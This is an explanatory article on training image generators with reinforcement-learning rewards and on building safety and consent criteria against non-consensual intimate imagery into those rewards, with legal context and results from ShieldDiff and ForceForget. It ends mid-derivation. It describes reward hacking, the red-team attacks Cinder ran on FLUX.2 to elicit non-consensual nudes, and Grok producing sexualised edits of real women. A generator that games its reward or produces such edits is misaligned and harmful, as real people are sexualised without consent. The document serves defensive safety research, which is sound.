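# Building safety and consent criteria into reward signals for image generation models

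## How image generators are trained with rewards

An image generator is a model that makes or edits pictures from a text prompt and, optionally, an uploaded picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned pictures. Many then add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the generator makes pictures, an automatic judge gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. The judge may be a classifier, a model of human preferences, or a vision-language model (a language model that also takes pictures as input).

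Rewards can also penalize pictures, and researchers have begun to use them for safety. Relevant harms include non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), or sexual or intimate pictures of an identifiable person who did not agree to them. They also include other misuse of a real person's likeness and generated pictures realistic enough to be mistaken for records of real events. A generator that avoids producing such pictures leaves fewer for a filter to catch. Most published rewards of this kind target nudity, because classifiers can detect it. Consent is harder to score because no judge can determine from the picture alone whether the person agreed to it.

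### From noise to picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise. At each step, a neural network that also receives the prompt estimates the noise in the current picture, and the program subtracts a little of it. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) explains that removing all the noise at once is extremely hard, so the model removes it in many small steps. To train the network, developers add noise to real pictures and penalise its errors in estimating that noise.

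Flow matching, the approach behind most recent generators, follows the same idea with simpler arithmetic. Let x₀ be a real picture and x₁ pure noise. Training mixes the two in varying proportions,

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1,

and the network learns to predict the direction from picture to noise, x₁ − x₀. To make a new picture, the program starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted direction backwards to t = 0. In both designs the network learns to reproduce the kind of pictures in its training data, whatever they show. No one has yet scored a finished picture.

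In 2023, two groups independently found ways to use such a score in training. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats the steps from noise to picture as a chain of decisions. Each decision is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner picture, given the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the judge scores the finished picture.

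No one can compute exactly how likely a diffusion model is to produce a particular finished picture, but this framing requires only the probability of each step. That is easy to compute because each step is a random draw from a bell curve whose centre the network supplies. Training can therefore raise the probability of every step that led to a high-scoring picture.

### The objective and the drift penalty

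The quantity that training tries to maximise is the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[ r(x₀, c) ]

θ stands for the generator's adjustable weights, c for a prompt from the training set, x₀ for a picture the generator makes for that prompt, and r for the reward. E is the average over prompts and pictures. The choice of prompts matters for safety almost as much as the choice of reward. If no training prompt tends to produce explicit pictures, the generator will make few of them during training, and a penalty for them will have little effect.

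Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), a method developed by Black and colleagues, can use any function that returns a number as a reward. They tried the size of the compressed image file, an aesthetic score derived from 176,000 human ratings, and a measure of how well the image matched the prompt. To measure the match, a vision-language model answered the question "what is happening in this image?" and a second program compared the answer with the prompt. They pointed out that any other question could be used instead, so the reward could also be based on a question about safety.

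The other 2023 method dealt with a side effect. A generator that trains on nothing but a learned reward may overfit to it and lose the skill it had before. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

maximise E[ r(x₀, c) ] − β · KL(tuned model ‖ original model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The weight β sets how strongly drift is penalised. Because the probability of a finished picture cannot feasibly be computed here either, Fan and colleagues proved that the sum of the divergences at the individual steps is an upper bound on the divergence of the finished pictures, and penalised that sum.

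### Group relative policy optimization

Much current work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came to image generation from language models. Older methods often train a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. For each prompt the generator makes a group of pictures, and the method compares them with one another. The advantage of picture i in a group of n is

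Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ),

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the judge gives four pictures 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the steps behind the first two pictures less likely and the steps behind the other two more likely, with the strongest push at the two ends. A cap on how much the probability of any step may usefully change in one update keeps the process stable.

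Advantages depend only on the relative differences between rewards within a group. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 give the same four advantages as the example above, so tiny differences between scores can steer training as strongly as large ones. More importantly for safety, if a prompt yields four equally explicit pictures and the judge gives each of them zero, all the advantages are zero and that prompt contributes nothing to training. According to *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026), which uses GRPO to suppress nudity and other unsafe content, scaling within each group also removes an imbalance between prompts. Rewards for unsafe prompts tend to be larger and more variable than rewards for harmless ones, which can make older methods overcorrect and damage unrelated concepts.

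Flow matching models needed an adaptation because their usual sampling procedure is deterministic. The starting noise fully determines the picture, so there are no random steps for training to make more or less likely. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added randomness to each step in a way that leaves the overall distribution of pictures unchanged. It also cut the number of steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times faster, and kept all 40 for normal use.

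Their experiments also show that the drift penalty helps preserve image quality or variety, depending on the reward, but slows training. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available generator, to draw the right objects in the right number, colour and position. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% with or without the penalty. On a separate set of prompts, though, an automatic quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. When the reward came from a model of human preferences, leaving out the penalty did not hurt quality, but the pictures converged on a single style.

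The fall in quality at unchanged accuracy is reward hacking, in which the score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, are less satisfied with the penalty as a remedy because it also limits how much the generator can improve. The penalty also makes safety training harder, since it pulls the generator back towards all of the original model's behaviour, including generating nudity. A developer who wants to remove that behaviour has to make the safety part of the reward large enough to outweigh the penalty.

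Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers in the field since mid-2025. Some newer methods drop the step-by-step probabilities. One of them, DiffusionNFT, sorts finished pictures into better and worse ones and trains on the contrast, which makes it up to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO.

### Learning from fixed pairs instead

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no judge during training. It starts from a fixed set of pairs, each with a better and a worse picture for the same prompt. Let a be the tuned generator's error in denoising the better picture minus the error of a frozen copy of the original, and let b be the same difference for the worse picture. The loss that training minimises is

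loss = −log σ( β·(b − a) ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a weight. The loss shrinks as the generator improves on the better picture relative to the worse one. The comparison with the frozen copy does much the same work as the drift penalty.

The best-known version, Diffusion-DPO, used more than 851,000 human comparisons to tune the generator Stable Diffusion XL, according to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025). For safety, the preferred picture in a comparison can be the harmless one. *AlignGuard* (2024) describes how a language model can write a safe counterpart to each unsafe prompt, changing the meaning as little as possible.

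It is unclear which approach is better for safety. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation and can be unstable, because every update needs new images from the current model and the generator can exploit flaws in the reward. Kumar and colleagues, who propose a rival to training on fixed pairs, object that such pairs do not adapt as the generator's output changes. This objection has some force, because a generator may start producing kinds of explicit images that no pair covers, but it holds only if the judge recognises those images as explicit.

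### What rewards contain today

Most rewards measure visual appeal and prompt faithfulness. *JoyAI-Image* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recent generator, from the Chinese retailer JD. Its reinforcement learning stage follows Flow-GRPO and combines several reward models. The paper names two of them, one for aesthetics and one for how well the picture matches the text, and neither scores safety. The developers deal with explicit pictures much earlier, by removing them from the training data.

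The editing version has its own reward mix and trains with DiffusionNFT. Google's Gemini-3-Flash, a vision-language model, scores whether the edit follows the instruction and whether the rest of the picture stays consistent with the original. HPSv3, a preference model, scores naturalness. The mix keeps the reward low whenever the instruction score is low, so that the generator is not rewarded for returning the picture unchanged. If a user asked for a real person in a photograph to be undressed, an edit that did so, kept the face recognisable and looked natural would score well on every criterion Song and colleagues list. Their data filtering may make such an edit harder to produce, but none of the listed rewards penalises it.

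### Where a safety criterion can enter

Developers can act at four points, and the first is the training data. Schramowski and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on part of a web-scraped collection and did not exclude images that the collection's creators had marked as possibly inappropriate. JD's developers did exclude explicit material. Filtering at this scale is expensive and hard to extend to a concept that becomes a concern only after training.

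The next step, training with a reward, changes the generator itself. A reward for following the prompt conflicts with safety when the prompt asks for something explicit, because it trains the generator to supply it. The developer therefore has to change what earns a high score on such prompts. Concept erasure also changes the trained model, usually without a reward, so that it no longer depicts a chosen thing such as nudity or one person's face.

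A prompt check stops or rewrites a request before the generator runs. Harmless wording can still produce a harmful picture, as Schramowski and colleagues found for Stable Diffusion. The last safeguard is the post-hoc filter, a separate check that can block a picture after it is generated. Stable Diffusion came with a classifier that withholds explicit pictures. Such a filter leaves the generator unchanged, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can remove it.

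### Measures and test sets

Researchers measure the safety of image generators with a small set of shared tools. One is NudeNet, an open detector that finds exposed body parts in a picture and gives each a confidence score. A body part counts as a detection if its score passes a chosen threshold. Some papers count detections, and others count pictures with at least one. The settings also differ. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses a threshold of 0.45 for one generator and 0.6 for another, to match earlier work on each. It counts four classes of body part for one set of test prompts and six, including the male chest, for three other sets. A picture of a bare-chested man can therefore count as nudity in some results and not in others, so NudeNet figures can be safely compared only within one table.

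The nudity removal rate is the percentage by which a safety method reduces nudity detections relative to the original model on the same prompts. Kumar and colleagues report 646 detections for Stable Diffusion v1.4, an early version. A method that brought this down to 65 would have a removal rate of about 90%.

The Q16 classifier covers a wider range of content, including violence. It uses CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers (embeddings), with an image's embedding close to that of a fitting description. According to *UnsafeBench* (2024), Q16 compares an image's embedding with two learned reference points, one for morally positive content and one for morally negative content, and labels the image according to whichever is closer. Researchers often run Q16 alongside NudeNet and classify an image as inappropriate if either tool flags it.

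Schramowski and colleagues released I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts", a test set of 4,703 prompts that real users wrote on themes such as nudity and violence. Many of the prompts look harmless. Neither the prompts nor the two detectors include information about who a depicted person is or what that person has agreed to.

Three other measures show whether a safety method has damaged the generator's ordinary abilities:

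| Measure | What it compares | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | The CLIP embedding of a picture with that of its prompt | Higher |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Statistics of visual features in a large set of generated pictures with those in a set of real ones | Lower |
| GenEval | The objects, counts, colours and positions that a detector finds with those the prompt asked for | Higher |

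FID doesn't measure whether images match their prompts, so a generator can score well on it without producing what users ask for. GenEval, the accuracy measure in the Flow-GRPO experiment, can serve as both a reward and a test. For counting prompts, Liu and colleagues calculated the reward by subtracting the relative error from 1, so a picture of three giraffes earns 0.75 if the prompt asked for four.

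## Writing the harms down as things a reward can score

A judge computes the reward from the inputs the developer gives it, usually the finished picture and the prompt. For an editing model, these may also include the uploaded picture. A harm can lower the reward only if the inputs contain some evidence of it. For NCII, misuse of a likeness and deceptive realism, the inputs cover only part of the definition, and the judge can't reliably score the rest without other information.

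### Three harms

Misuse of a likeness is broader than NCII because the picture need not be sexual. It covers any picture of a recognisable real person that is used for a purpose the person has not allowed, such as a fake product endorsement. The third harm is deceptive realism, in which a generated picture passes for a record of a real event.

| Harm | Visible in the picture | What the prompt or upload may add | What neither contains |
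|---|---|---|---|
| NCII | Undress, a sexual pose or act, a recognisable face | The person's name, or the photograph the user wants to change | Whether the person agreed, to what and for how long |
| Misuse of a likeness | A recognisable face or other distinctive feature | The name, and sometimes the purpose | Whether the person allows this use, and where the picture will appear |
| Deceptive realism | A photographic look, a believable scene | A reference to a real event or place | Whether the event happened, and whether viewers will see a label |

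A photographic look is harmless in itself, and many users want it. The same realistic picture of a flooded street can serve as a film storyboard or as false news. EU law deals with this mainly through disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), deepfakes have to carry a label and AI-generated content has to carry machine-readable marks. A visible label is usually added after the picture is generated, so a reward for the picture cannot take it into account. The reward can still penalize a photographic look when the content would do damage if people believed it, such as a named politician under arrest.

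For likeness, a judge can score whether a real person is recognisable and whether the prompt points to a risky use, but not whether that person gave permission. This gap matters most for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), where the law is also most precise.

### NCII as a conjunction

Let S mean that the picture is sexual or intimate, I that a real person in it is identifiable, and C that this person consented to it. Then

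NCII = S and I and not C.

All three conditions must hold. A judge works with probabilities, so its estimate takes the form

P(NCII) = P(S) × P(I | S) × P(not C | S, I),

where the vertical bar means "given that". A classifier can estimate whether the picture is sexual. A name in the prompt or a face-matching program can help with identity. Nothing comparable exists for consent. Suppose a woman uploads her own photograph and asks for a nude version, and a colleague of hers then submits the same photograph with the same prompt. The two pictures may be identical. A judge that receives only the photograph, the prompt and the result must give both the same score, and it will be wrong about one of them. A larger judge or more training data would not change that.

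Without a consent record, the judge can only estimate how often people consent in cases that look like this one. If 5 in 100 such requests had consent, treating them all as non-consensual would be wrong 5 times. The wording of a prompt can shift the estimate, since a request that mentions an ex-girlfriend is more suspicious than one that mentions a self-portrait. But users can leave out the incriminating words or write that the person agreed.

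The two possible mistakes also differ in cost. Let m be the cost of letting a non-consensual picture through and w the cost of penalising a consensual one. Penalising is the better choice whenever

P(not C | S, I) > w / (m + w).

If missing a case of abuse is 20 times as bad as a wrongful penalty, the judge should penalise a sexual picture of an identifiable person whenever the chance that the person did not consent is above 1/21, or just under 5%. It should therefore penalise such pictures even if nine in ten of the people shown had agreed. The figure of 20 is only an illustration, but any ratio of that order has the same practical result. Without a record of consent, the developer treats consent as absent and penalises every sexual picture of an identifiable person, including pictures of people who did agree.

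### What consent has to cover

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains a new ban on NCII generators, requires "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" for the particular generation or manipulation. Consent therefore depends on the use as well as the person. Someone who agrees to appear in a swimwear catalogue has not agreed to a generated nude, and someone who posed nude for a photographer has not agreed to new pictures made from the old ones.

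Consent can also end. The regulation requires services intended to make intimate pictures to collect and demonstrate consent in line with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which lets people withdraw consent at any time. A usable consent record therefore has to state who gave permission, to whom, for which uses and until when, and the person who gave permission must be able to cancel it.

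Training handles withdrawn consent badly because the changes a reward makes to the generator's weights persist. If a developer trains a generator in January to depict someone who has agreed, and that person withdraws consent in March, the generator can still depict them. It seems safer to use the reward to teach a general default against sexual pictures of identifiable people, and to have a separate check look up the current consent record at each request and decide on exceptions. The generator, or a second version of it, must then still be able to make the pictures people have allowed.

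A user's assurance of consent is a poor substitute for a record of it. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examined the most-visited "nudifier" sites, which offer to undress people in uploaded photographs. The sites' main response to the law appeared to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they have consent. To avoid harming anyone, the investigation tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected the picture on content grounds, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

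The picture showed no real person, so nobody's consent was missing, and the test cannot prove that the sites would have accepted a real victim's photograph, though it does make a serious check look unlikely. Mantzarlis proposes that regulators either get full access to how the sites process pictures or set up a legally protected test using donated photographs. Developers who want to test a judge on consent realistically also need real people who have agreed to be in the test set.

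### Four cases under different rules

The scores of these four images depend heavily on the choice of rule. The first is a nude of a fictional adult. The second is a nude of a real adult made without their consent, and the third is the same nude made with consent. The fourth is an edit that leaves a real person clothed but puts them in a sexual pose or revealing outfit without their consent.

A nudity-only rule penalises exposed intimate parts, and a likeness-only rule penalises any recognisable real person. The combined rule penalises sexual pictures of recognisable real people, with "sexual" covering sexualised clothing and poses as well as nudity. If a consent record is available, the combined rule does not penalise pictures that the record permits.

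| Picture | Correct result for NCII | Nudity only | Likeness only | Combined, no consent record | Combined, with consent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional nude | No penalty | Penalty (wrong) | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| Real person's nude, no consent | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| Real person's nude, with consent | No penalty | Penalty (wrong) | Penalty (wrong) | Penalty (wrong) | No penalty |
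| Clothed, sexualised edit, no consent | Penalty | No penalty (wrong) | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |

Most published safety rewards rely on the nudity-only rule, which gets three of the four cases wrong. It is right about the non-consensual nude, but for a reason unrelated to consent. A developer may still want a generator that makes no nudes at all, for instance because children use the product, and the penalty on the fictional nude then enforces a content policy.

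The likeness-only rule does as well in the table as the combined rule without a record only because all four pictures are sexual. If a user uploads a holiday snapshot and asks for a sunnier sky, the likeness-only rule penalises the result and the combined rule does not. A generator trained with the likeness-only rule would learn to spoil ordinary portraits.

The table also assumes perfect judges. In practice, the combined rule misses a picture if either of its checks does. If a sexual-content classifier catches 90% of the relevant pictures and an identity check catches 80%, and their mistakes are independent, the two together catch only 72%. Multiplying the conditions makes the rule more precise about what it penalises, but it also lets more of the relevant pictures through.

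### The labelling rule in the FLUX.2 tests

A close real-world counterpart to the combined rule comes from Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, hired the outside firm Cinder to try to get NCII and child sexual abuse material out of its FLUX.2 models before releasing them. Human labellers classified the results. A picture counted as potential NCII on the basis of several factors, including whether

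- an individual in it was in a state of undress, and
- that individual was still identifiable from the prompt, the input images or general knowledge.

The word "potential" is accurate because the published criteria do not test for consent. Cinder's rule is the combined rule without a record of consent, which suits a safety test in which the attacker has no permission to show.

The identity condition gives a reward designer three places to look for evidence of who is depicted: general knowledge, the prompt and the uploaded photograph. General knowledge is enough for a film star whose face most people recognise. A name in the prompt can identify someone even if the face is a poor match. For a private person, the uploaded photograph may be the only evidence, and a judge that receives only the finished picture will not recognise them. The word "still" matters because an edit that undresses the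 figure but also changes the face beyond recognition may no longer identify anyone, unless the prompt does.

Some of Cinder's attacks tested this boundary. They included requests to undress a clothed person, splice several people into one figure, or merge several pictures into one forbidden scene. A composite may combine one person's face with another's body, so the judge has to compare it with every uploaded picture. The labellers also recorded which defence the model used, such as ignoring the prompt, cropping the picture or obscuring part of it. Developers could make the same distinctions in a reward, because rewarding a cropped nude teaches a generator something different from rewarding a fully clothed portrait, even though neither shows visible nudity.

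Undress is a narrower criterion than "sexual". A fully clothed person in a sexual pose does not meet the published undress factor, although the labellers had other factors to consider. The rule for child sexual abuse material was broader, covering apparent age, nudity anywhere in the frame and other sexual or suggestive features. Consent is irrelevant there because a child cannot give it, and a reward should penalise such material whether or not the child is identifiable.

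### The EU ban

The European Union's ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. It has the same structure as the conjunction, with realism as an additional condition.

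The preamble defines its terms precisely enough to turn much of the text into questions for a judge. Intimate parts include the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. Realism means that the face, voice or body appears credible and lifelike. The setting may be absurd and the body need not match the person's real one, so a lifelike nude of a real woman standing on the Moon would count as realistic, but cartoonish and physically impossible bodies would not.

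This differs from deceptive realism because nobody has to believe that the woman was on the Moon, or even that the picture is a photograph. A label saying "AI-generated" may remove the deception, but the woman has still been made into sexual material against her will. A developer who reuses one realism score for both harms would therefore get some cases wrong.

Edits need a comparison. The ban does not cover a change to an existing intimate picture that neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor alters the sexual activity shown, such as a new background or better contrast. Let e be a judge's score for exposure. The relevant quantity is then

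Δe = e(edited picture) − e(uploaded picture),

and a positive value is the warning sign. A judge that looks only at the edited picture would treat brightening an old nude and undressing a clothed person alike.

The ban applies to providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, in two situations. The first is when a system exists to make such material. The second is when such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome of a general-purpose generator without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent them and correct misuse. The preamble's examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, guardrails on prompts and filters on outputs. The preamble does not mention rewards, but training a generator to avoid NCII fits with refusal training.

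Duties on providers matter especially because the AI Act does not apply to people who use a system for purely personal purposes, as Winer (2026) notes in *Apps that make fake nudes of real people are now banned*, though other laws may still punish those users. Mantzarlis also found that at least two nudifier sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download. Such sites have little reason to add a filter, so any safeguards the developer trained into the model may be the only technical obstacle.

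### How much is "reasonable and adequate"?

An obvious criticism of the standard is that it is vague. The regulation sets no maximum failure rate, list of test prompts or minimum number of attempts that a generator must withstand. A developer whose model produces NCII in 1 of 1,000 attacks cannot tell from the regulation whether that rate is acceptable. Yet the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

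The preamble answers part of the criticism. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, though the preamble leaves "sufficiently" open. The provider has to take into account foreseeable misuse, including ways around the safeguards that need no significant technical modification. What is reasonable depends on the system and, for corrective measures, also on how the provider distributes it. Developers therefore need test results, and the tests should include attempts at circumvention. A safeguard that was adequate in 2026 may no longer be adequate as others improve.

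The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect, with feedback open until 8 January 2027. These may add detail, but even the final version is unlikely to settle every case. The existing *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* are non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the prohibitions mean. Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a law that covers both a small editing app and a model with open weights, and a fixed failure rate would encourage developers to tune their models to the official test. For now, developers have to choose their own threshold and be able to justify it.

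### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 applies later, when someone publishes a picture. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person without consent, under conditions that differ for adults and minors. It also covers AI-made pictures, which it calls "digital forgeries", but only if they look to a reasonable person like authentic pictures of the individual. This realism test is stricter than the EU's and could exclude the nude on the Moon.

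A reward can use the Act's tests of content and identity, but not its publication test, because the judge scores each picture before anyone knows whether a user will publish it. The developer therefore has to target the picture itself, as the EU ban does.

The Act also obliges platforms to take reported pictures down within 48 hours. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, contrast this deadline, which the UK shares, with EU rules that set no fixed time for removal. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, to deepfake pornography. They found manipulated sexual pictures of eight women online, but many other matches were old search entries or pages that placed a link to a nudifier next to a politician's portrait. Shultz and colleagues conclude that regulators should measure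 success by prevention rather than by takedowns, which favours safeguards that work before a picture exists.

### Why nudity is too narrow: the Grok edits

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to alter photographs of women and girls. Many requests were for bikinis, underwear or see-through clothing rather than full nudity. The women had posted ordinary pictures, and the altered versions often appeared in public replies to them. A detector that counts exposed intimate parts would score a typical bikini edit as safe.

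Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported the political agreement on the EU ban as a response to global outrage over non-consensual nudes made with Grok. The final text excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity, so many of the bikini edits would fall outside the ban. The preamble does not mention see-through clothing, so it is less clear whether the ban covers those edits. A developer who copies the legal definition into a reward will leave much of what Grok produced in that episode unpenalised.

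The problem also continued after the first promises to fix it. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (June 2026) reported that a WIRED investigation had found highly sexualised pictures of prominent women still on the platform. Grok's developer, xAI, removed the links that WIRED had found. The presence of these pictures on the platform does not by itself show that Grok could still make such pictures in June.

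A wider criterion can apply the EU's before-and-after comparison for edits to sexualisation as well as exposure. If a woman in the uploaded photograph wears a suit and the edit puts her in a bikini, exposure of intimate parts stays at zero but sexualisation rises. If she was already wearing the bikini and the user changes only the beach behind her, neither score should change. The criterion will still penalise some legitimate edits, such as when a swimwear shop's try-on tool replaces a customer's clothes with a bikini at her request. Only a consent record can distinguish that edit from the same one made without consent.

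## Scoring sexual content

Most published safety rewards score only sexual content, which is one of NCII's three conditions. ShieldDiff and its successor ForceForget tune the generator. A method from October 2026 trains a small network to steer an unchanged generator while it makes a picture.

### ShieldDiff: a nudity detector and a prompt score

Han, Mohamed and Li (2024), in *ShieldDiff*, used DDPO to tune Stable Diffusion v1.4. They trained it through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The researchers multiply NudeNet's confidence score for each class of body part by a factor that reflects how revealing the class is, and combine the results with the CLIP score. The reward amounts to

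r(x₀, c) = CLIP(x₀, c) − Σₖ wₖ·sₖ(x₀),

where sₖ is NudeNet's confidence for class k and wₖ is the factor for that class. The July version of *ShieldDiff* (2024) lists five classes as unsafe: exposed buttocks, female breasts, female genitalia, male genitalia and anus. All other classes count as safe, so a picture of someone in underwear loses nothing.

With the nudity penalty alone, any picture without nudity scores well, even if it doesn't match the prompt. Han and colleagues found that without the CLIP term, the pictures were somewhat worse and matched their prompts less well, though they show this with examples rather than measurements. But the CLIP term compares the picture with the whole prompt, including its explicit words, so on an explicit prompt it rewards what the nudity term penalises. The factors have to be large enough for the nudity term to outweigh the CLIP term.

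After training, 97.8% of the pictures for the 931 sexual prompts in I2P contained none of the five classes, as did 97.6% for user-written prompts from DiffusionDB and 97.73% for a list of highly explicit prompts. NudeNet supplied both the reward and these results. Han and colleagues call the figures nudity removal rates, but they measure the share of clean pictures, not the reduction from the original model. An untuned generator already does fairly well on this measure. *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) reports 78.3% on I2P's sexual prompts for Stable Diffusion v1.5, a close relative of the original model. If the original model scored about the same, ShieldDiff cut the share of pictures with a detection from about 22% to about 2%.

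On harmless prompts taken from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, the training worsened FID from 19.6 to 24.6. The CLIP score barely changed, from 26.39 to 26.25, and a learned aesthetic score rose from 4.68 to 4.92. One possible explanation is that training moved the generator towards a more polished, less photographic style.

Removal rates need to be paired with a second measure, as results for the concept erasure method SalUn show. SalUn had a 100% removal rate on I2P's sexual prompts, but it often produced a fully clothed person regardless of the prompt, and its FID was 38.2. Han and colleagues therefore proposed multiplying the CLIP score by 1 minus the highest nudity score in the image. ShieldDiff scored highest on this measure for I2P and DiffusionDB, but three of the five other methods scored higher on the list of explicit prompts.

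### ForceForget: a caption without the explicit words

Han and Li, two of the three researchers behind ShieldDiff, later removed the conflict between the two terms by no longer comparing the picture with the user's prompt. Their training prompts are just four words: "nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic". The judge then scores each picture in four steps:

1. An image classifier gives the picture one score for the class "neutral" and one for the class "porn".
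2. BLIP, a captioning model, describes the picture, for example as "a nude woman with blond hair".
3. A word filter deletes the sexual terms, which leaves "a woman with blond hair".
4. CLIP measures how well the picture matches this cleaned caption and a fixed target caption, "a photo of person wearing cloth".

The safety score is a signed sum of the two classifier scores,

r_safe = α·p_neutral + β·p_porn, with α = 1 and β = −2.

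A picture with scores of 0.9 for neutral and 0.05 for porn gets 0.8, and one with 0.1 and 0.85 gets −1.6. The alignment score is

r_align = CLIP(x₀, cleaned caption) + CLIP(x₀, target caption).

Han and Li rescale both scores to the range from 0 to 1 and add them:

r = λ₁·r_safe + λ₂·r_align, with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1.

The alignment score serves partly as a second safety score and partly as a way to keep the pictures coherent and about people. Despite its name, it does not measure prompt faithfulness, because the cleaned caption describes whatever the generator drew, and any picture that BLIP can describe well will match it. The cleaned caption also does little against nudity, since a nude woman with blond hair still matches "a woman with blond hair", but the target caption pushes towards clothing.

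Han and Li found that DDPO with this reward removed nudity only slowly, so they added a "safe adapter", a small trainable layer that changes how the generator uses the last 4 of the 77 text positions it reads. Short prompts leave only padding in these positions, so changing them disturbs the meaning less than changing the first ones would. The results below come from the reward and the adapter together. The full training took about 12 GPU hours.

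On I2P's 4,703 prompts, NudeNet detections fell from 810 with the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 to 38 after training. Of those 38, 28 were armpits, bellies or feet. Detections of breasts, genitalia and buttocks fell from 435 to 10. Training used only four words, so this drop across thousands of other prompts is good evidence that the generator learned something general about nudity. A different classifier supplied the reward, so the drop is also less likely to reflect the quirks of one detector.

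These totals count body parts, not pictures. In *Selective Amnesia* (2023), 1,000 pictures of naked people yielded more than 1,000 breast detections. A manual review in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found that NudeNet both reports nudity where there is none and misses real nudity. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that blurred patches, male torsos and covered-up people can all trigger false detections. Some of the 10 remaining detections may therefore be false, and NudeNet may have missed some nudity.

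ForceForget reduces image quality about as much as ShieldDiff does. FID rose from 19.6 to 26.7 and the CLIP score fell from 31.33 to 30.53. Han and Li also show cases where harmless prompts produce degraded pictures, and note that earlier work found reinforcement learning can push generators towards a cartoon-like style. The generator still drew recognisable celebrities in 90.7% of test pictures.

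The method also worked on the larger Stable Diffusion XL, though that test is weaker evidence because the untuned model already produced clean pictures for 94.63% of I2P prompts. Training raised this to 99.03%. The safe adapter needs changes to fit FLUX models because those models process text and pictures together.

### How much do the weights matter?

Han and Li varied the two weights in the reward and also trained with each score alone. The table shows the share of clean pictures from I2P's sexual prompts and the CLIP score on harmless captions. The first three rows come from runs of 60 epochs (rounds of training), and the last two come from runs of 50.

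| Safety weight λ₁ | Alignment weight λ₂ | Clean pictures | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97.96% | 30.79 |
| 1 | 2 | 91.41% | 30.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 81.95% | 31.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 96.13% | 29.84 |
| 0 | 1 | 93.89% | 31.01 |

In the third row, where the safety weight is doubled, the share of clean pictures fell from 97.96% to 81.95%, barely better than the 78.3% for an untuned model. This is odd, because doubling the safety weight should, if anything, remove more nudity. Dropping the alignment score puts even more relative weight on safety, yet the share was back at 96.13%. It is hard to think of a real effect of the weights that would produce this pattern.

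Chance differences between training runs seem a more likely explanation. Han and Li report one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, and the results of their other tests are similarly erratic. When they varied how many text positions the safe adapter changes, the share of clean pictures was 83.67% with 8 positions, 96.78% with 16 and 83.35% with 32. They conclude that equal weights work best, but the evidence is weak.

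The same doubt applies to the weights inside the safety score. Setting β to −1 instead of −2 reduced the share of clean pictures from 97.96% to 82.92%, which Han and Li take as a sign that a larger penalty helps. If the classifier divided all its confidence between "neutral" and "porn", however, the safety score would be

α·(1 − p_porn) + β·p_porn = α − (α − β)·p_porn.

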